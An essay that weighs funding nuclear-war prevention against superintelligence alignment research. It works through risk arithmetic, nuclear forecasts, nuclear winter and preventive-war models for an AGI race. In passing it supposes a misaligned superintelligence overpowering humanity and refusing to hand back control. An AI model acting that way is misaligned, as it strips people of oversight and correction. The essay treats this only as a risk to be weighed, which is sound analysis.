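# Nuclear war during the arrival of AGI or superintelligence safety research: how to decide which comes first

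## The choice and the two arguments about it

Preventing nuclear war and making superintelligent AI safe draw on some of the same money and people. Foundations, government offices and researchers who want to reduce the risk of global catastrophe can work on either, but money and time spent on one are unavailable for the other. The two dangers may also coincide. Companies are trying to build AI that could do most of the thinking people now do for a living, and some analysts expect war between nuclear powers to become more likely as such systems get closer.

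Some people conclude that surviving a nuclear war in those years comes first, and that research on controlling superintelligence can wait or be left to cheap machine labour later. Others conclude that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be so much worse that work on it should come first. A foundation with a fixed budget can put 80 percent into one field and 20 percent into the other, and a researcher can change fields after five years, so neither has to side wholly with one camp. To decide, they need to know how much good the next dollar or the next researcher would do in each field. Economists call this marginal value, and it can differ a great deal from the average good that a field has done so far.

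### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though writers differ on how capable it must be. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on how society should get ready for advanced AI, require a system to match or beat the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch such systems, declines to draw an exact line between the two because his argument does not depend on it. The distinction matters to someone dividing a budget, because a war could break out after AGI arrives and before superintelligence does, and AGI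 systems might do a good deal of safety research in the same interval.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The worry about superintelligence is that people could not correct a misaligned one, because it could overpower them. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that chimpanzees are intelligent but their fate depends on what humans decide, and that humans could end up in the same position under a more capable AI. "Superintelligence research" here means research on making superintelligence safe, not on building it.

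The transition period is the stretch of years from now until advanced AI has settled into a stable order, or has failed to.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The second half comes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is one of several later papers that adopt his wording. Ord gave Fitch two examples in which people survive. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors live as foragers and can never rebuild. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can remove it.

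Researchers use "catastrophic" for a much larger class of events than "existential." *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as a subset. A large nuclear war would clearly be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if the survivors could not recover. The existential share is the fraction of possible nuclear wars from which they could not recover. People who disagree about priorities often disagree about this number without saying so.

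### State risk and transition risk

Nuclear war and misaligned superintelligence also differ in how the danger depends on time. Bostrom separated "state risks" from "step risks" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Ord makes the same division in *The Precipice* but calls step risks "transition risks." The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with originating the distinction, although a few mentions of it are older than his book.

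A state risk persists for as long as some condition lasts, so exposure to it grows with time. Asteroid strikes are the usual example. One is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could. If the chance in any one year is p and does not change, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty.

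A transition risk comes from making a particular change. The danger depends on how well people prepare for the change, not directly on how long they wait to make it. Suppose the first superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of being disastrously misaligned. That chance is the same whether developers finish it in 2030 or 2040, unless somebody uses the extra decade to reduce it.

Nuclear war is mainly a state risk. Several countries hold nuclear arsenals, no higher authority can settle their disputes, and each year this continues brings another chance that a crisis or false alarm will end in war. Misaligned superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, and the EA Forum's entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example. Because exposure to a state risk adds up over time, there is a standing reason to reduce it as early as possible. For a transition risk, there is no general presumption in favor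 of hurrying or waiting.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) combines the two arguments in one picture of total risk, which rises slowly while humanity waits and then jumps when the first superintelligence appears. After that it probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the superintelligence can prevent any others. Delay therefore gives alignment researchers more time, but it also adds years in which something else can go wrong.

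Bostrom compares the situation to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The daily chance of a fatal heart attack is small but adds up. Surgery might kill the patient at once or might bring many more years of life, and a more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits. In his models, the best waiting time depends on how quickly safety work lowers the risk of the launch. The longest waits are best when progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. A funder can seldom choose the launch date, but can try to lower the yearly chance of war or to improve the odds that the launch goes well.

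*Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he judged the state risks of remaining in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. That judgement concerned a world in which AI had not yet begun to disturb relations between countries.

The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI systems take over scientific and technological research, so that military technology changes very fast. Its author expects the risk of all-out war to rise as that period approaches, because some of the conditions that now keep the peace would disappear. If this is right, the yearly chance p will rise for some years and may fall later, so the decades without nuclear war since 1945 are a weak guide to how high it will go. Part of the nuclear danger would then be a transition risk too, caused by the same change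 that causes the danger from misalignment.

### The case for putting nuclear war first

The argument for nuclear priority has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The transition period is a filter, meaning a stage that a civilisation may fail to survive and must pass before anything later matters.
2. A nuclear war could happen in that period before anyone has built superintelligence.
3. Intelligence that arrives later cannot help people who did not live to see it.
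4. Nor can it repair agreements that had to exist beforehand.
5. So the danger that comes sooner, nuclear war, has the first claim on effort.

The second premise depends on timing. AI might eventually help governments negotiate, inspect one another's weapons and make promises that rivals can trust. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the risk will rise before such tools are strong or trusted enough to use. However, the essay does not draw the conclusion in line 5. It leaves open whether misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the biggest risk connected with AI. It recommends that the world give more attention to misalignment, and much more to the other ways the period could end in catastrophe.

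Some people treat the "Great Filter" argument, the source of the word "filter", as evidence for the first premise. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation that spread among them. At least one step between the birth of a star and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If the hard step lies in humanity's future, it is probably something that stops civilisations for good. *Superintelligence 27* reports a suggestion from Kenzi Amodei that a runaway superintelligence is a poor candidate for that step, because it would colonise space as visibly as its makers would have. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight than they usually get.

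This reasoning is not specific to nuclear war, and Amodei's version ends by giving extra weight to dangers nobody has thought of. One reader of the post objected that an AI could destroy all life on Earth and then stay on Earth. Another thought that the known dangers, even added together, do not look deadly enough to explain the silence, which suggests that the hard step is already behind us. The first premise does not depend on this astronomy, only on the observation that people have to survive the next few decades to benefit from later ones.

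Read literally, the third premise is about people killed in the war, and it is plainly true of them. But if most of humanity survived, the war would delay superintelligence without ruling it out, and the survivors would face the alignment problem later. Defenders of nuclear priority can answer that the survivors would be in a worse position to deal with it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution. Ord calls such a condition an existential risk factor, which means that it may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself but raises the chance that something else will. He told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century.

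The premise is also stronger on some moral views than on others. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, based on the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which includes everyone who might ever live. On the first view, a war that kills a billion people is the same kind of loss as extinction and perhaps an eighth as large. On the second, extinction is a far greater loss than a war from which humanity recovers, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

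The fourth premise concerns things that people must arrange in advance. A state that fears a rival will become superior wants a promise about how the rival will use that superiority, and the promise is worth most before the rival has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that agreements to share power after AGI, for example, are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research.

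### The case for putting alignment first

The opposing argument is shorter.

1. Misaligned superintelligence is likelier than nuclear war to be an existential catastrophe.
2. If superintelligence is aligned, it can handle the remaining dangers, nuclear war among them.
3. So alignment comes first.

The first premise contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is about severity. If each disaster happened, the AI disaster would be more likely to be permanent. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* takes the view that a nuclear war would not kill nearly everyone or erase most technological progress. The argument also assumes that an AI system able to overpower humanity would have no reason to hand control back, so humanity would have no chance to recover.

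The other claim is about total risk, which also depends on how likely each disaster is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites that figure in describing AI as among the largest contributors to total risk. The figure is one philosopher's estimate from 2020. Ord said in the conversation with Fitch that such probabilities have to rest on the best available evidence and some forward reasoning, because nobody can run repeated trials of an existential catastrophe.

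Someone could accept the claim about severity but doubt the claim about total risk, for instance because they think misalignment will be easy to prevent.

The second premise has support from several sources. Bostrom writes that aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war and counter new biological weapons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* allows that it might prevent all further existential risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people who expect superintelligence commonly think either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and AI solves the other problems. They reject this view, partly because they think some of the other problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does.

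### What the answer turns on

Most of these premises are compatible. Someone can believe that a nuclear war might come before superintelligence, that later help would be no use to its victims, and that misaligned AI is still more likely than nuclear war to end human history. The conclusions conflict, and in them "first" can mean either earliest or highest priority. Nuclear war may come earlier without deserving more of the budget, and the next dollar may not do the most good when spent on the graver danger. To use either argument to divide the money, one has to estimate five things.

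- The probability of nuclear war in the transition period, including whatever a race to AGI or errors by AI systems would add to it.
- Severity, which for nuclear war means mostly the existential share.
- Deferral, the practice of leaving a problem to be solved later by more capable and cheaper AI. Both sides rely on it. People who put nuclear war first would leave much of alignment to AGI, and people who put alignment first would leave much of peacemaking to superintelligence.
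- What additional effort buys. A danger that nobody knows how to reduce is a poor use of the next dollar however large it is, and a smaller one with a cheap and neglected remedy may be an excellent use.
- Side effects of each kind of work on the other danger. A pause in AI development could give alignment researchers time, but *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a temporary pause might make the period after it more explosive, particularly if some states went on working in secret.

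It makes sense to take them in that order. Probability and severity together determine how much there is to lose, and deferral determines how much of the work has to happen now. Only then can one ask what a given sum would achieve against one danger and how much it might worsen the other. The last step combines the answers in a single calculation, because humanity has to survive both dangers and money spent against one is worth more when the chance of surviving the other is high.

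## Estimating the nuclear risk of the transition years

The nuclear danger of the transition period depends on how many years it lasts, how likely nuclear war is each year, and what fraction of such wars humanity would never recover from (the existential share). The first two give the chance of a nuclear war during the period, and multiplying that by the existential share gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

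### How long the period lasts

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The first milestone in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The group compared real events with its scenario and concluded that AI has progressed roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. If progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027.

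Programming is only one kind of cognitive work, so AGI would probably come later. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a median date of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. The forecasts in the group's update assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so government action to slow AI would make the dates later.

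The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

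Differing definitions may explain part of the gap between 2030 and 2050. The panel counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that could speed up weapons research might arrive well before one that met all these conditions.

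Ord thinks disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to plan for a wide range of dates. His own median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several, including Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

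On any of these forecasts, the transition period will outlast the arrival of AGI, partly because people may not agree on when it arrived. Ord compares its approach to walking up a mountain into a cloud, where the haze thickens so gradually that the hikers cannot say when they entered it. The later milestones may also come long after the first. In simulations, one of the AI Futures forecasters allowed for a gap of anywhere from a few months to more than ten years between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI.

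Nuclear war is possible because rival states hold arsenals and do not trust one another, and the arrival of the first AGI will not by itself change that. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, expects military organisations to absorb AI so slowly that their capabilities will keep changing for years rather than months. The nuclear balance could therefore be least stable some time after AGI appears. It would become safe only once governments reached a durable new arrangement, perhaps with the help of AI.

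Five years is a reasonable short case, and 25 years is a reasonable long one. A five-year period ends only about a year after Kokotajlo's median date, so it is short even for someone who shares his forecast. A 25-year period ends about when the panel's median expert expects AGI to arrive.

### Adding up the years

If nuclear war is a state risk with a constant yearly probability p, the chance of at least one war in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. At 1 percent a year, the risk is 4.9 percent over 5 years, 22 percent over 25 and 63 percent over a century.

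Someone unsure about T can average the risk over its possible values, weighted by how likely each is. If 5 and 25 years are equally likely, an annual risk of 1 percent gives a total risk of 13.6 percent. Forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates, which makes the average wait longer than the median wait. A planner who uses only the median date will therefore tend to underestimate the total nuclear risk.

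The yearly probability may also change. The risk over the whole period is then one minus the product of the chances of surviving each year. Suppose p is 0.3 percent in ordinary years and 3 percent in two years of intense rivalry over AI. The risk over five years that include those two is 6.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if all five were ordinary. A few bad years can account for most of the danger in a period, and an average taken over a calmer century would not reveal them.

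### Forecasts of nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which leaves very little data for estimating p. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over several months. The participants could not agree on which base rate to start from. Counting the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event gave a rate of one in 77 years, or 1.3 percent a year, while counting only wars that killed a large part of humanity gave a rate of zero.

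Because no nuclear war has happened since 1945, some estimates use the "rule of three." If an event has not happened in n years, 3/n is roughly the highest yearly probability still compatible with the record at the 95 percent level. For the 81 years since 1945, that limit is 3.7 percent. The record therefore rules out very high yearly probabilities but not moderate ones. If the true risk had been 1 percent in every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been 44 percent.

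Other participants counted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and false alarms, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. This method uses more of the evidence, but it requires guessing several unknown probabilities instead of one. Governments may also have kept some near misses secret.

The table gives the tournament's median forecasts for nuclear war and AI. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts in the nuclear rows are only 13 nuclear specialists, and those in the AI rows are AI specialists.

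| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe before 2030, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. People who would prioritize preventing nuclear war can cite the first estimate, and people who would prioritize AI safety research can cite the second.

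The AI figures need more caution than the nuclear ones. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many superforecasters expected AI to advance slowly. Extinction is also a poor measure of what people fear from AI, because humanity could survive but permanently lose control. The choice of participants may have affected the figures too, since 42 percent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

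The largest survey of nuclear specialists came two years later. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts with several years of relevant work behind them and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A total probability P over T years is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Over 21 years, that is about 0.24 percent a year for the experts and about 0.05 percent for the superforecasters.

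The experts divided the risk fairly evenly among Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, though the median expert gave such a conflict only a 5 percent chance.

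In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley collect several more estimates. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5 percent, while Shulman and Thornley put it at around 3 percent. Luisa Rodriguez combined forecasts by experts and superforecasters to estimate a 0.38 percent annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated an annual chance of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent that such a war would grow out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. For the forecasting website Metaculus' project *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), professional forecasters gave a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. They thought it would most likely start with an accident or a false alarm.

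| Source of forecast | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dies | 0.05% |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.05% |
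| Rodriguez | War between the US and Russia | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, 2022 only | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |

These events differ in size, which makes some of the agreement suspicious. The tournament's threshold of ten percent of humanity is about 800 million deaths, some 80 times the 10 million that Williams and colleagues used. A war that passes the lower threshold must be at least as likely as one that passes the higher, and is probably a good deal likelier. Yet the two sets of superforecasters gave almost the same yearly rate. The samples and years differed, but it still seems unwise to read much into differences smaller than a factor of two or three.

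Individual forecasts can differ far more than medians do. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their answers ranged from 0.02 percent to 0.000000005 percent, so the highest was about four million times the lowest. Forecasters have also earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within months. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that forecasters are accurate over decades.

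### Nuclear relations in 2026

Most of these forecasts predate the events of 2026. In February New START expired, leaving no treaty limit on the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it partly to Russia's war in Ukraine and partly to American fears that the US arsenal was becoming too small as China's grew. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, held every five years, ended without consensus on a final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

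Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, but that trend appears to be ending. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) put the world total at about 12,241 weapons, more than 90 percent of them Russian or American, and reported that experts expected the number to rise soon. China is expanding its forces and in July 2026 tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time. President Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its arsenal. The United States is building a larger missile defence called Golden Dome. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for several days in May 2025, and India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

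It is hard to say how much all this raises p. Metaculus tried to measure the effect of New START in advance by asking forecasters for the chance of a US-Russian nuclear exchange by 2035 in two cases. In a copy from December 2024, the median answer was 3.9 percent in Metaculus' *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced*, which is the case that came about, and 3.6 percent in Metaculus' *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced*. The treaty may not account for all of this small difference, because governments that fail to agree on a treaty are probably on worse terms to begin with. Only 24 people answered the first question and 15 the second, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that these forecasters gave less weight to the treaty than to the state of relations between the two countries.

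More recent surveys do not give a probability usable in the formula. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, conducted in late 2025 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Twenty-two percent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years. That is the share of people who thought nuclear use likely enough to predict. Someone who put the chance at 30 percent would presumably have answered no, as would someone who put it at 1 percent. Since more than 40 percent expected another world war in the same decade, many evidently expected the great powers to fight without using nuclear weapons. And 85 percent expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons.

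The larger uncertainty is how AI itself will change p. Williams and colleagues did not ask their respondents to assume that AGI would arrive before 2045. They did ask about an advance that made ballistic missile submarines easier to detect, but it did not change the median forecast. This is surprising if hidden submarines are the surest form of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Shulman and Thornley mention the opposite view, that most of this century's nuclear risk comes from future technologies that cast doubt on that capability. If so, the risk is concentrated in the years when such technologies arrive, and a yearly rate averaged over the whole century is too low for the transition.

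*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives a rough way to estimate the risk without knowing whether AI will raise or lower it. Rapid AI progress might be as likely to cut the yearly risk to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. If today's risk is 0.24 percent, those outcomes are 0.024 percent and 2.4 percent, which average about 1.2 percent, five times today's risk. Cotton-Barratt then argues that an increase is more likely, mainly because a state that expects to fall behind could have reason to attack first. Even without that argument, uncertainty about AI is a reason to use a higher p than the surveys give.

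### The existential share

Dividing the forecast chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by the forecast chance of nuclear war gives a rough estimate of how often such wars would be existential catastrophes, which no one can observe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent, which implies a share of 2 percent. In the 2022 tournament, dividing the forecasts of nuclear extinction by those of nuclear catastrophe gives about 2 percent for the superforecasters and 7 percent for the nuclear experts.

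Ord's figure for AI over the same century is 1 in 10, a hundred times his nuclear figure. It combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AGI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives. He thinks a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an AI catastrophe, so most of the hundredfold difference comes from the small share of such wars that he expects to be existential catastrophes. Someone who accepted his probability of war but thought humanity would not recover from a fifth of such wars would put the nuclear figure at 1 in 100, a tenth of the AI figure. The AI figure may itself be out of date and too low. Ord now gives roughly a 90 percent chance of transformative AI within a century, so if he kept the 20 percent, the AI figure would be about 18 percent.

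All these shares are ratios of separate guesses, and a ratio of two medians may not match what any single forecaster believes. Extinction is also narrower than existential catastrophe. Each share applies only to the kind of war in its denominator. The definition used by Williams and colleagues includes wars that kill 20 or 30 million people, which humanity would almost certainly survive, so their yearly rate needs a lower share than the tournament's rate does.

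#### Nuclear winter

In a nuclear war, blast, fire and radiation would kill many people, mainly in the countries under attack. The main threat to people everywhere is nuclear winter. If enough soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it could block sunlight around the world. Shulman and Thornley cite research, including a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, suggesting that the smoke would take years to disperse and that temperatures and rainfall would fall far enough to kill most crops. Drawing on that study, they assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people. Rodriguez estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion in expectation.

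Other researchers doubt that the climate effects would be so severe. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2018 paper by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The disagreement is largely about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Participants in the tournament raised similar doubts. Modellers have relied partly on volcanic eruptions, and nobody knows how closely the effects of an eruption match those of a burning city. The results also depend on the number, type and location of the explosions and on the season.

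Some participants suspected that politics had influenced the severe results, because many of the scientists who study nuclear winter have also campaigned for arms control. One team pointed out that this proves little, since a scientist might exaggerate to promote disarmament but might equally start to campaign after seeing the results.

The dispute affects the forecasts. The tournament's nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe but seven times their probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about whether a war would happen. Shulman's position is between the extremes. Compared with Rodriguez, he expects a severe winter to be less likely, fewer warheads to be used and emergency measures to prevent more starvation, but he still expects deaths in the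 billions.

#### Recovery

Someone can accept the worst famine estimates and still give a low existential share, because even 5.5 billion deaths would leave more than 2.5 billion people alive, about as many as lived in 1950. Several tournament participants thought extinction very hard to bring about. A war among the great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and some people live in places that nobody would target, such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. Under Ord's definition, a war would not count as existential if civilisation eventually recovered, even if rebuilding took many thousands of years.

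An argument for a higher share needs grounds other than the number of deaths. Survivors might rebuild under the kind of permanent tyranny that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The war might also involve more than nuclear weapons. Cotton-Barratt writes about all-out war in general, which at present probably means nuclear war, and he notes that biological weapons could be even more worrying. A war fought late in the transition, with weapons that AI had helped to design, might be harder to recover from than one fought with today's arsenals, and the forecasts above may not account for that.

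Published estimates of the chance of nuclear extinction or a similar outcome over roughly the next century range from 0.005 percent to 1.58 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison. The highest is about 300 times the lowest. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary much less, so much of that range must come from differing estimates of how likely a war would be to cause such an outcome.

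### Would a war make later AI safer?

A nuclear war could also affect the existential risk from AI, and some people might think it would reduce that risk. If humanity is heading for a disaster with superintelligence, a war that wrecked the world economy could prevent it. Survivors would have more time to work on alignment and a fresh memory of how destructive technology can be.

Cotton-Barratt considers this in a footnote and thinks it unlikely. He expects most technology to survive a war and the surviving powers to be more hostile and less careful. They would still know that powerful AI was possible and much of how to build it. On this view, the war would cause some delay but end the cooperation that makes delay useful.

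This is a judgement rather than a finding, and it is least certain about how long a war would delay AI. Advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of them. A war that destroyed chip factories could hold AI back for longer than the rest of the economy, and nobody knows how governments would behave after twenty years of rebuilding. But the war would also harm alignment research, since many researchers live in or near cities that would be likely targets, and a starving country would have little to spend on their work.

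A nuclear war's effect on later AI risk may matter more than the chance that the war itself is an existential catastrophe. Suppose that humanity would never recover from 2 percent of nuclear wars, and that the other 98 percent would raise the chance of a later AI catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent. Total existential risk would then be 2 percent plus 98 percent of 15 percent, or 16.7 percent, compared with 10 percent without a war. The greater danger from AI accounts for 4.9 of the 6.7 percentage points added. If the chance of a later AI catastrophe instead fell to 5 percent, the total would be 6.9 percent, so the war would lower existential risk by 3.1 points while killing perhaps billions of people. Someone who estimates that 10 percent of nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes may be including a rise in later AI risk, and need not believe that nuclear winter would kill almost everyone.

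### Illustrative figures

Round numbers make it easier to compare nuclear war with AI. If the yearly probability of nuclear war is 1 percent and the transition lasts 5 years, the chance of a nuclear war in that period is 4.9 percent. If a nuclear war would have a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the existential risk from nuclear war during the transition is about 0.5 percent.

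These numbers are not estimates. A yearly probability of 1 percent is about four times the median of the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed and twenty times the median of their superforecasters, although the possible effects of AI are a reason to choose a number higher than both medians. An existential share of 10 percent is also higher than the 2 to 7 percent implied by Ord and the tournament. But 5 years is a short period. With 25 years and the other two numbers unchanged, the result is 2.2 percent.

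When the probabilities are this small, the result is close to the product of the three numbers, so a reader who prefers a different value for one of them can scale the result in proportion. If the existential share is 1 percent instead of 10, the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next five years falls from about 0.5 percent to about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

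## How a race to AGI could lead to deliberate nuclear war

Most forecasts of nuclear war do not assume that AGI will arrive, so they are little help in estimating how a race to build it would affect the risk. Such a race could give a government a reason to start a war deliberately, even if its leaders were rational and preferred peace. Whether they would depends mainly on how far and how fast AGI shifts power between states, and on whether a state that falls behind can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

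### Why rational states fight

War harms both sides, so there should normally be some settlement that both would prefer. Suppose that one state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the value of whatever they are disputing by fighting. War is then worth 50 percent of that value to the first state and 30 percent to its rival. Both would do better under any agreement that gave the first state between 50 and 70 percent. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon considered three reasons why states might fail to reach such agreements: private information, commitment problems and indivisible issues.

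Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not easily have corrected the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

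AI could make such misjudgements more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that a government can count its rival's planes and missiles, but even specialists measure AI capabilities badly. A state that had found a way into its rival's military networks could not prove it without helping the rival fix the vulnerability.

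A commitment problem arises when two states would both gain from a deal but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. A state whose power is growing may sincerely promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have a strong incentive to ask for more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. Its rival may therefore prefer to start a preventive war, fighting while it still has a good chance of winning because it expects to face a stronger opponent later.

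An issue is indivisible if the two sides cannot split it. Fearon thought indivisibility a less important cause of war, since states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too, because two states could draw lots for something they cannot divide if each trusted the other to accept the result. AI might still produce disputes of this kind. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the example of a state that opposes anyone building powerful AI, facing others determined to build it.

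If power shifts quickly, the commitment problem is the most serious of the three. Spies, inspections and negotiations can reduce private information, but a commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides agree about who would win now and who would win later. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the other side for each small loss as it occurs, but a sudden shift may be too large to offset with anything the rising state can offer in advance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and similarly concludes that commitment problems especially contribute to a significant risk of war before one state builds it.

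### A two-period model of preventive war

A simple model shows when the declining state would attack. In each of two periods, now and later, the states dispute something worth 1. The declining state weights the later period by w, which can be greater than 1 because "later" may cover many years. The rising state would win a war with probability p now and q later. War does the declining state damage worth c, counted once.

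If the declining state attacks now, the winner controls what is at stake in both periods. The attack is therefore worth

(1 − p)(1 + w) − c.

If it waits, the rising state can concede at most everything at stake today, which is worth 1. Later the rising state will be able to claim a share q and leave the remaining 1 − q. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + w(1 − q).

The first expression is larger than the second when

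w(q − p) > p + c.

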